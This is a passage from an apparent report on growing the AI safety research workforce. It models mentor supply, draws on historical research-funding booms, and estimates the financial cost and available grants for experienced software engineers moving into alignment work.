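So few jobs are hard to reconcile with the placement rates that fellowships report. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyzed more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found, as a preliminary result, that around 80% still worked in AI safety. If 80% of 2,000 fellows went on to work in AI safety in 2026, they would add 1,600 people in one year, twice the narrow count. The true number of new people would be lower, because some fellows work on policy and about a fifth of the alumni had done more than one fellowship. Even so, either the field has many more jobs than the narrow count includes, or fellows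 from today's much larger programs will find work less often than earlier ones did.

About 11% of the alumni took another fellowship afterward. Some of them may have been waiting for a job, though a second fellowship can also teach people something new.

### How quickly can mentors train more mentors?

A simple model shows how supervision could limit growth. Let *S*(*t*) be the number of mentors in year *t*. Each mentor trains *m* newcomers a year, and a share *q* of those newcomers become mentors after *T* years. Every year a share *d* of mentors leave the field or stop mentoring. Then:

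*S*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*) × *S*(*t*) + *q* × *m* × *S*(*t* + 1 − *T*)

The first term is the number of mentors who stay, and the second is the number of former trainees who are now ready to mentor. Here *T* is the time until a person starts supervising others, which is longer than the time to productivity.

In the long run, the number of mentors grows by the same factor *g* every year. Putting that into the equation and dividing by *S*(*t*) gives:

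*g* = 1 − *d* + *q* × *m* ÷ *g*^(*T* − 1)

With *m* = 1, *q* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.05, the field grows 15% a year if newcomers can mentor after one year (*g* = 0.95 + 0.2 = 1.15), and about 10% a year if they need four (0.95 + 0.2 ÷ 1.10³ ≈ 1.10). These values are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured *q*, *d* or *T* for alignment. One newcomer per mentor is close to MATS's ratio of 1.2 in a single program, though a mentor who takes part in several programs a year trains more.

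The table starts from the four-year case and changes the values shown.

| Values | Growth per year | Years for mentors to double |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 1, *q* = 0.2, *d* = 0.05, *T* = 4 | 10.0% | 7.3 |
| *T* = 2 | 12.7% | 5.8 |
| *T* = 1 | 15.0% | 5.0 |
| *m* = 2 | 18.8% | 4.0 |
| *q* = 0.4 | 18.8% | 4.0 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 3.9% | 18 |
| *d* = 0.10 | 6.5% | 11 |
| *m* = 2 and *q* = 0.1 | 10.0% | 7.3 |

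As the last row shows, giving each mentor twice as many newcomers does not increase the number of new mentors if the crowding halves the share who become mentors. If *q* × *m* is smaller than *d*, the number of mentors shrinks.

A field also grows more slowly at first than its long-run growth rate suggests. Suppose a field has 100 mentors and nobody yet in training. If newcomers take four years to become mentors, the field will have 86 mentors after three years and 115 after five. If they take two years, it will have 157 after five years, and if they take one, 201. If AI outperforms human researchers in 2027 or 2028, anyone who starts now and needs four years will become a mentor too late to make much difference.

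The illustrative values may be too pessimistic. For the number of mentors to grow by 25% a year with *T* = 4, each mentor would have to produce 0.59 future mentors a year, about three times the 0.2 assumed here. Mentors may in fact produce that many, or the number of researchers may have grown faster than the number of mentors. The model also leaves out established machine-learning researchers who join the field. They can supervise immediately and need training only in what is specific to alignment.

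### Where experienced engineers make a difference

In the model, experienced newcomers help most if they become mentors sooner or more often. If every newcomer were ready after two years instead of four, growth would rise from 10% to 12.7%. If 30% of them also became mentors, instead of 20%, growth would reach 20%. But if only 10% did, growth would be 4.6%, lower than with young newcomers who take four years. An engineer who becomes a good researcher but never supervises anyone does useful work but doesn't help the field train more people.

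Engineers who have led teams already know how to give feedback and help a colleague who is stuck, so they could be ready to manage researchers long before they have the research taste to choose questions for them.

Fellowships mostly train younger people. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Kidd, reports that the median MATS fellow is 27 and that a fifth of fellows have no bachelor's degree. A program trying to expand the field's capacity could favor applicants who have supervised others, then track how many of its alumni become mentors, which a placement rate does not measure.

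### When other fields had more researchers than posts

American mathematicians faced a sudden influx of highly trained competitors after the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet authorities had restricted contact with the West for decades, so Soviet and American mathematicians had specialized in different subjects. From 1984 to 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics. Few people expected the collapse, so Americans had not chosen their subjects with Soviet competition in mind.

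After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated. About 30% of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's 2012 summary of Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. Borjas and Doran used records of every mathematics paper from the past 70 years to compare Americans whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose research did not, before and after the influx.

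The Americans whose research overlapped most with the émigrés' became less productive and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The weaker ones among them more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly replaced those the Americans no longer produced, so total output did not grow much. The émigrés' students did better over their careers than other students at the same universities, but the losses among the affected Americans' students were larger than that gain.

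The émigrés needed no supervision, so a shortage of mentors can't explain this result. Comparisons between countries suggest that people competed for both jobs and journal space. If the number of alignment jobs were fixed, retrained engineers might displace other researchers in the same way.

Alignment differs in that the number of jobs is growing. Its most useful results also don't have to compete for journal space, because a company can use two good tests for deception at once. Newcomers are therefore most likely to displace others where many of them learn the same popular method and apply to the same few employers.

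### When money grew faster than people

More money doesn't immediately produce more research if the number of qualified people stays the same. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used national wage survey data to show that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay. The effect was strongest in specialties close to defense work, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the pork barrel* reports that civil and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defense, got no such raises. This makes a generally strong economy a less likely explanation.

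Goolsbee calculated that conventional estimates of the effects of government research spending could be 30% to 50% too high. If a program is estimated to have added 130 to 150 years of research work, the true figure could be about 100, with the rest of the money going to higher pay for work that people would have done anyway. Higher pay also made research more expensive for companies that received no government money.

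The results look better over longer periods. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined major postwar changes in the research budgets of five US agencies and found that increases in nondefense budgets led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run.

The effect of new alignment funding depends on whom it pays for. The software profession is so large that employers could hire many more engineers without raising software pay generally. Senior alignment researchers are few, so a sudden increase in funding would mostly raise their pay or move them between organizations. Retraining engineers could make the supply of supervisors respond more to funding, but only after the years it takes those engineers to become supervisors.

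### When funding surged and then stopped

The US government doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, an increase of about 15% a year. It then held the budget roughly constant, so the budget's value fell after inflation. Supporters in Congress had wanted to spread the doubling over ten years, or about 7% a year. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) concluded in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the surge and slowdown caused considerable problems in the job market for researchers. When the number of grants fell, researchers each submitted more proposals, which put extra strain on reviewers.

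The doubling does not seem to have produced much high-quality research, and it made some problems worse for younger scientists, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For*. This is partly because training takes so long. Someone who began a five-year PhD in 2002, near the height of the boom, finished in 2007, four years after the growth stopped.

Some of these problems were older than the doubling. The National Academies report that 55% of biology PhDs had a tenure-track academic research position within six years in 1973, compared with 18% in 2009. These figures leave out jobs in companies and government, so they don't prove there were too many biologists overall. In PBS's *U.S. biomedical research overcrowded, underfunded, critics say*, four critics argue that training programs produced more scientists than universities, companies and government could absorb.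 Two NIH leaders replied that there was "no definitive evidence" of a surplus.

Alignment also risks a sudden loss of funding, because so much of its charitable money comes from one source. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, probably supplies well over half of it. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, hundreds of people could be looking for work at the same time. Engineers would suffer less than the biologists did, since they could usually go back to software.

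Freeman and Van Reenen recommend steady growth and "bridge funding" for researchers between grants. They also favor younger researchers over equally good older ones, because younger people have more years to use what they learn. By "younger" they mean people with about 20 years of research ahead, which would include most 40-year-old engineers. If AI takes over much of the research within a few years, age matters even less.

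### Are jobs and money the real limit?

The best evidence against a shortage of mentors is the number of people who apply to mentor at MATS, a fellowship. For the winter 2024–25 program, 87 people applied to mentor, and together they wanted about 223 fellows, nearly three times the 80 MATS expected to accept. Another 115 people applied to mentor in summer 2025. According to Kidd, mentor applications have been growing by 50% a year, and MATS accepted only 27% of them for winter 2026. With more money, staff and space, MATS could presumably have trained more people.

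But not all of these volunteers would have been good mentors. Twelve advisors rated the applicants for winter 2024–25, and MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, plus some with lower ratings to keep the research varied. Some of the mentors it chose took fewer fellows than it offered them, and the program ended up with 77 fellows. Supervising a fellow for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, so finding enough willing mentors doesn't necessarily mean employers can supervise more staff.

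In some large organizations, the limit is clearly the number of positions. MATS Research found that internal headcount rules had kept these organizations from growing even when they had the capacity to.

Hiring managers also say they see more good candidates than they can hire. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), an interview study, reports that one organization received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. It also reports that one manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who appeared qualified for the next stage. An older essay, *There should be more AI safety orgs*, describes a hiring round in which many more candidates met a reasonable standard than the organization could employ.

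First impressions of applicants can be wrong, however. One organization in the interview study found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Much of this evidence also concerns operations jobs, so it is little help in judging whether research applicants are ready to work without close supervision.

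Funding limits some research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. With more money it might have funded some of the other 41 shortlisted applications, though it may have rejected them on quality.

Elsewhere, money is available but too few people can distribute it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers handle hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety and have to pass up promising opportunities because they lack time. Hiring more grantmakers is difficult because the most suitable people are senior and already do important work.

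Kidd takes the opposite view, that employers have the money and the need to hire but can't find people who meet their standards. In the interview, Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. Organizations growing this fast are hardly short of jobs to fill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Those programs have mentors and money, so they must either lack good enough applicants or be poor at recognizing them.

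The limit on hiring seems to depend on the employer. AI companies can pay for more people but struggle to manage rapid growth, while academic researchers more often lack money. Supervision is probably the more common limit for technical jobs, but the evidence is mostly employers' impressions. A better survey would ask each organization how many more people it would hire if it had money for more posts, and how many if it had one more senior researcher at no cost.

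### Research managers and larger groups

Research managers plan projects, coach researchers and clear obstacles, while mentors judge the research itself. Suppose a mentor spends five hours a week on each newcomer, and a research manager takes over three of those hours. The mentor could then supervise five newcomers in the ten hours that two used to take, which would raise *m* in the model by 150%.

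Kidd says that people who can do this work are the type most in demand at organizations with 10 to 30 staff, and that they are hard to find because they need both management skill and research experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that a great research manager does not have to be a great researcher. Experienced engineers who have led teams are therefore strong candidates, and may become useful sooner as research managers than as independent researchers.

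Nobody seems to have compared fellows who had a research manager with similar fellows who did not. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thinks MATS's biggest problem is that almost none of its staff are great researchers, which makes the program harder to steer. If so, research managers can't replace mentors' judgment, though they can save mentors time.

Mentors can also supervise people in groups. In MATS's summer 2024 program, the median fellow shared a mentor with one other person, and in the following winter's program, with two others. Managers at AI companies may supervise far more people. Kidd mentions a manager on Anthropic's alignment science team who had 18 direct reports, and says such teams need new hires who can soon manage others.

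Larger groups raise *m*, but they could lower *q* if newcomers get too little individual feedback. MATS tracks its alumni's publications, so it could check whether fellows from larger groups publish less. The comparison would need to account for differences between mentors, because MATS gives more fellows to the mentors it rates most highly.

### Shorter work trials

Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials, which they thought would let them assess four to five times as many candidates as three-month placements do. The shorter length alone would only about triple the number, so employers would also have to assess more people at once, with less supervision for each.

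A short trial helps employers find capable people who lack contacts in the field, and the surprises in the interview study suggest that it would reveal things a résumé doesn't. But it trains hardly anyone, and four weeks reveal even less about a researcher's independence than a three-month fellowship project does. Short trials would therefore suit engineering jobs better than jobs that require research taste.

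An easier remedy is for mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers who trust the mentor would then know more about the fellow without running a trial. The evaluations would be much less useful if mentors rated nearly everyone highly to help their fellows get jobs.

### New organizations

Kidd argues that AI safety needs many more founders. At 25% growth a year, the field would be six times as large after eight years. Kidd discusses making it 10 to 100 times as large in that period, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. New organizations create jobs and let people manage others sooner than they could at established ones. Apollo Research, which came out of MATS, is a successful example.

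Founders of new organizations are often senior researchers, and those who spend a year raising money and hiring have less time to mentor. Their organizations then need senior staff too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders.

The critic who commented on Kidd's essay also objects that if the goal is only to employ more people, large organizations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can already absorb many. The critic adds that as a field grows, more people learn how to look like good candidates, which makes every signal of quality less reliable.

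Kidd replies that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores improved. That doesn't fully answer the second objection. Applicants who have learned to look good would also push the acceptance rate down, and coding scores are weak evidence of research judgment. The ratings are better evidence, but the mentors have changed, and newer ones may value different skills.

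### University posts

Universities already employ many people who supervise research. A machine-learning professor who takes up alignment can supervise students almost at once, so the field doesn't have to wait for that newcomer to become a mentor. The Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions, which suggests that many academics are interested. The project has £27 million, so its first 60 grants would average £450,000 if they used all of it.

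This helps mid-career engineers less directly, since few could live on a student's income for the length of a PhD. University groups could instead employ them as research engineers. Experienced researchers would then supervise the engineers, and students would have a colleague who knows how to build reliable software.

Short-term grants are a poor basis for such posts. In February 2026, the British government announced that a second round of the Alignment Project was due to open (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). On the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI now says that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A professor who takes on a PhD student needs to know that the money will last at least four years, and an engineer will want similar assurance before leaving a secure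 job.

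## What keeps experienced engineers from moving, and what would help?

A well-paid engineer who quits to retrain can lose more than $100,000 in pay before finding out whether anyone in alignment will hire them. Most of that loss comes from the months spent studying and looking for work, and a grant covers only part of it. Employers can spare engineers most of the loss by hiring them straight from their current jobs, as some already do for engineering roles.

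### What a move costs one engineer

An American engineer who earns $215,000 a year is near the bottom of the top tenth of software developers by pay. The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, and the top tenth earned more than $214,670, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

The engineer quits, studies full-time for two months, completes a ten-week fellowship and then spends four months looking for a job. At about $17,900 a month, those 8.3 months add up to $149,000 in lost pay. The MATS stipend of $5,000 a month replaces about $11,500 of that, leaving a loss of about $137,000 before tax. The free housing and meals save little for someone still paying a mortgage. Some fellowships pay less. Pivotal Research offered £6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks in London in early 2026, plus meals and support for travel and accommodation.

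Nobody seems to have published how likely an experienced engineer is to find a job after a fellowship. The example uses 50%, close to the 49% of respondents in MATS's 2024 survey who were working or interning in alignment. That may be too high, and MATS treats its 2025 survey as an upper bound on the program's impact. The figure also applies only to people who get into a fellowship, though an engineer can wait for an offer before quitting.

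Pay in the new job varies widely, even among nonprofits. FAR.AI's *Senior Research Engineer* advertises $150,000 to $250,000. METR (2026) offers an infrastructure engineer $285,548 to $428,581, and METR's *Careers* page says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies. One leading AI company has advertised $350,000 to $500,000, plus equity, for a technical job that lists safety papers as useful experience.

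The expected gain over the move and the three years after it is:

chance of a post × (new pay − old pay) × 3 − cost of the move

This assumes that an engineer who doesn't find a job returns to software at their old salary. With a 50% chance of a job at the middle of FAR.AI's range, the result is 0.5 × (200,000 − 215,000) × 3 − 137,000, a loss of about $160,000. The table shows the result of changing one assumption at a time.

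| Change to the example | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| None | −$160,000 |
| Stipend of $10,000 a month | −$148,000 |
| Chance of a post 25% | −$148,000 |
| Chance of a post 80% | −$173,000 |
| Job search of 1 month | −$106,000 |
| Job search of 6 months | −$196,000 |
| Old pay $136,000 | +$13,000 |
| Old pay $380,000 | −$521,000 |
| New pay $357,000 (middle of METR's range) | +$76,000 |
| New pay $425,000 (middle of the AI company's range) | +$178,000 |

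An engineer's old and new pay affect the result far more than the stipend does. Engineers already know what they earn, so the most important assumption is which employer hires them. Assuming the AI company's pay instead of FAR.AI's improves the result by $338,000, while doubling the stipend improves it by less than $12,000.

In the nonprofit case, a better chance of being hired makes the engineer's financial result slightly worse, because the new job pays less than the old one. The chance matters much more when the new job pays well. At the AI company's salary, the engineer breaks even with a 22% chance of being hired, and at METR's with a 32% chance.

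The $380,000 in the table is the median total pay for a senior engineer at Google, according to *Google Salary Levels in 2026*, a post on the careers blog The Interview Guys that relays pay packages people reported to another website. An engineer earning that much could expect to lose about $184,000 even with a 50% chance of the AI company job. The Google figure includes stock but the AI company figure doesn't, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

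A newcomer may also start on junior pay, as the retrained Danish workers did, and earn less than the middle of an advertised salary range.

### What people who tried to move describe

The interview study that reported 670 applications for one post also covers experienced professionals' attempts to enter AI safety. It includes 25 new interviews from 2026, 18 with people making the move and 7 with organization leaders and recruiters. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, and 13 people called this the most complicated career change they had made.

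Many people in the sample sought roles in operations, policy or communications, so the findings apply only partly to engineers. Most had come forward after reading the researchers' earlier article about how hard such moves are, so the sample probably overrepresents people with bad experiences. It also mixes people who had found work with people who were still looking. The counts below can't show how common a problem is.

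Hiring took a long time. One person applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests. Another completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who hadn't seen the earlier work. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. But leaving a post empty also has drawbacks, especially for organizations that expect AI to advance quickly.

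Employers also struggled to judge experience from other fields. Three organizations said so directly, and nine candidates didn't know what employers wanted to see. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events someone had attended. One candidate was advised to build something to show initiative, but nobody could tell them what to build.

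This should be less of a problem for engineers. A programming test works equally well for someone from a bank and someone from an AI company, and safety organizations employ people who can judge the result. An engineer can also show an employer a reproduced paper or a working test for dangerous behavior. But an engineer applying for a research post still has to show research taste, which employers can learn little about from years of product work.

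Jobs could attract hundreds of applicants and still stay open for months. This may be partly because each application gets so little time. Reported reading times ranged from 30 seconds to about 5 minutes per résumé. At those rates, reading 670 applications takes about 6 to 56 hours before the first interview. AI has also made reading résumés less useful, since some applicants submitted ones tailored so closely to the advertisement that they couldn't discuss the experience listed.

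Seven interviewees wanted better feedback. Without it, a rejected engineer can't tell whether to study machine learning for another six months, apply to different employers or give up. One organization has tried sending the same general comments to everyone rejected at a given stage, which takes little effort and would at least help applicants narrow down why they were rejected.

Seven of the professionals came to feel they couldn't keep going. One described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand." Three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship, and five had started their own projects.

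The closest case to an engineer's is that of Marais, a freelance web designer and developer. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes about six months of volunteering for two safety organizations, which included redesigning and rebuilding a website, while paid work became almost a side project. By June 2026, Marais had promising leads but no contract. Advisers had repeatedly suggested writing in public. Ben West, who hires for such roles, replied that candidates should instead show success in the work they want to be hired for. For an engineer, that usually means writing code, which takes up evenings but doesn't require quitting a job.

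### Inviting people instead of waiting for them

Organizations could also approach experienced people directly. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* models this on Praxis, an event whose organizers used competition results to find the most successful debaters of the past decade. They invited these debaters, gave them some reading and held two days of talks and discussions with people from the field. They are now helping those interested with applications.

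Under the proposal, organizers would repeat this for other professions, then offer a transition grant to participants who decide to move. The grant would pay for the move and reassure people with successful careers that they are wanted in the field. Organizers would also match participants with advisers or a co-founder to start something new. The workshops would cover many kinds of AI risk briefly and leave out the field's internal disagreements, because they are meant to make people want to join.

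Engineers leave a better record of their work than most professionals, so organizers could look for people who maintain widely used machine-learning libraries or have built large computing clusters, and invite them without an open call. Invitations would also reach people who don't know they qualify, a problem Danish caseworkers saw among injured middle-aged workers. But the Praxis proposal gives no figures on how many debaters changed careers, and winning debates is very different from doing alignment research, so Praxis is weak evidence of how many engineers would move.

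One reader suggests that the obstacles may be useful because they select for commitment, but concedes that family responsibilities stop some committed people too. An engineer with savings and no children can afford to lose the $137,000 in the cost example much more easily than an equally committed one with a mortgage. Asking applicants to reproduce a paper in the evenings would test commitment more fairly, though parents of young children would still find it harder.

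The reader also doubts that people can learn much in a weekend. This is a strong objection to treating the workshop as training, but not to using it to interest people in alignment work, which both sides agree a short event can do.

The most serious objection is that recruiting quickly could damage the field's judgment. People can repeat a summary of the main positions on AI risk without being able to reason from any of them. The reader worries that skilled debaters might persuade others to follow the wrong strategy. Hiring many such people could make sense if AI will soon improve itself rapidly, but the reader thinks the field should then knowingly accept the long-term harm.

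How much this matters depends on the job. An engineer who keeps a computing cluster running has little influence on which research an organization pursues, at least until a promotion, while a founder decides that from the first day. The workshop and grant therefore look safer for engineers than the last step of the proposal, which would put newcomers in charge of new projects soon after they arrive.

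### What transition grants cover

BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* pay $20,000 to $200,000 to people who move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot has awarded 84 grants totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000 each. The average grant equals three and a half months' pay for the engineer on $215,000 and would cut the cost of the move from $137,000 to about $74,000. A grant at the top of the range could cover the full cost.

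Applying for a BlueDot grant takes about 45 minutes and a decision takes about two weeks, much less time than an eight-month hiring process. Recipients also get advice and sometimes introductions. They have to send weekly updates, and they return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. But they can't keep even a part-time job, so the grant doesn't suit an engineer who wants to test the work before giving up a salary. BlueDot can't send money to China or India, which excludes engineers in two very large software industries.

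A smaller grant fits that test better. BlueDot's *Grants* page lists 1,359 Rapid Grants for projects and exploration, totaling $4.3 million and averaging about $3,200 each. That wouldn't replace much of an engineer's pay, but it could buy computing time for an evening project.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is a broader program, open to people at any career stage. Its examples include a former senior machine-learning engineer who wants six months to study and explore options. It also funds degrees, which BlueDot generally doesn't. One recipient, Alexandra Souly, used the grant to leave a software engineering job at Microsoft and take a master's degree in machine learning. After an internship at a university research center, Souly joined the UK AI Security Institute and now tests models for misalignment.

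That shows the route can work, but Coefficient Giving chose which recipients to profile and doesn't report how many others it funded or how they fared. Bryce Cai, another recipient, estimates that the move would have taken several months longer without the grant, which would mean the grant added a few months of work rather than a whole career.

BlueDot publishes no outcomes for its transition grants either. It looks for applicants who have already taken concrete steps toward the field and doesn't require that they need the money to move. This makes failure less likely, but it also means some recipients would have moved anyway. Coefficient Giving tries to fund only people who couldn't get enough support elsewhere, which should add more people to the field per grant if it can identify them.

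Both organizations could learn more by tracing applicants who narrowly missed a grant and comparing them with recipients. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 training programs, recommends this kind of comparison and notes that much of the evidence is already public, on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Programs would need applicants' consent or another sound legal basis to use their old applications. By the same calculation as for the MATS lottery, about 90 people in each group would be enough to detect a 20-percentage-point effect, so BlueDot's 84 recipients are almost enough. Analyzing engineers separately would require many more people.

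### Learning without a long break from work

Part-time courses let engineers find out whether they like the subject with little commitment. BlueDot's courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or over several. An engineer who studies five hours a week would finish in five to eight weeks. A course is long enough to understand the main problems and decide whether to go further, but far shorter than the few hundred hours Google DeepMind's test allows for reproducing one paper.

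The programs' outcomes are unclear. BlueDot advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but according to the audit, it defines neither the roles nor the group of graduates it counted. The audit found that none of the 17 programs published a comparison group and only two published response rates for the surveys behind their claims.

Fellowships take much more time. For the fellowship that begins in January 2027, Anthropic (2026) requires strong Python programming and an interest in its mission, but not a PhD or earlier machine-learning experience. That makes engineers eligible, but over the four-month program our engineer would give up about $72,000 in salary, less the stipend. The audit also reports that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without any stipend. That figure leaves out people who never applied because they couldn't afford to, so it doesn't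 show that programs could stop paying stipends.

Remote work removes another obstacle, the need to relocate. FAR.AI hires senior research engineers in most countries if their working day overlaps with Berkeley's by at least two hours, but METR strongly prefers people who can work in its Berkeley office. For someone whose partner works or whose children attend school elsewhere, being able to stay put may matter more than the difference in salary.

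### Hiring engineers as engineers

Some safety organizations already hire people for their existing skills. For its infrastructure job, METR requires eight years' experience with cloud systems and lists knowledge of AI safety as only "nice to have." For its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* job, which involves running models on tests and checking the results, it requires strong software engineering and lists research taste as only "nice to have." That job pays $286,000 to $503,000.

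FAR.AI describes its senior post as suitable for an experienced software engineer who wants to move into safety research. Candidates need expertise in machine learning, high-performance computing or technical leadership, so an applicant doesn't have to be a machine learning expert. All candidates must have mentored other engineers or scientists, so the post also helps with the shortage of people who can supervise.

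An engineer can go through most of this hiring process while still employed. FAR.AI uses a 72-minute programming test, a short call, two one-hour interviews and a paid trial of one to two weeks, and it may find an alternative for people who can't take the time off. METR's in-person trial usually lasts about two days. As described, both processes are much less demanding than the worst ones in the interview study.

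Someone hired this way avoids the $137,000 cost of the move. The engineer on $215,000 would give up $15,000 a year at the middle of FAR.AI's salary range, and would earn more than before at the middle of METR's. They could learn research methods from colleagues while doing useful work. Job advertisements don't show how many people these employers have hired from outside the field, or how many of those hires later moved into research. Either figure would be more useful than another survey of fellowship alumni.

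Engineers who need some training first would benefit from a conditional offer. An employer would interview them while they still had a job and promise a post if they completed an agreed fellowship or project to a set standard. Removing the four-month job search would save our engineer about $72,000, more than an average BlueDot transition grant. If they also prepared in the evenings, they would lose pay only during the fellowship, about $30,000 after the stipend. The employer would take on the risk that its needs could change before the engineer finished, so conditional offers suit growing organizations with several similar posts to fill.

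### Moving within an AI company

Engineers who already work at AI companies can move into safety work most easily. Someone who transfers from a product team to a safety team can keep their salary, and the new manager can ask colleagues about their work instead of relying on a résumé. The engineer also becomes productive sooner because they already know the company's systems.

The audit of training programs doesn't cover internal transfers, so it doesn't show how often engineers move this way or whether they stay. The companies could report how many engineers ask to transfer, how many succeed and how many are still on a safety team a year later. They could also offer six-month placements with a guaranteed return to the old team, so engineers could try the work without risking their position.

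If the company would otherwise have hired someone equally good from outside, a transfer saves training time but adds nobody to the safety workforce. Where headcount rules limit the size of safety teams, managers have to create more posts before transfers can help.

Transfers also don't help the nonprofits and government institutes that check the companies' work. Those organizations have few engineers to move, so they need to recruit from elsewhere, and the companies they evaluate are the competitors that pay the most.
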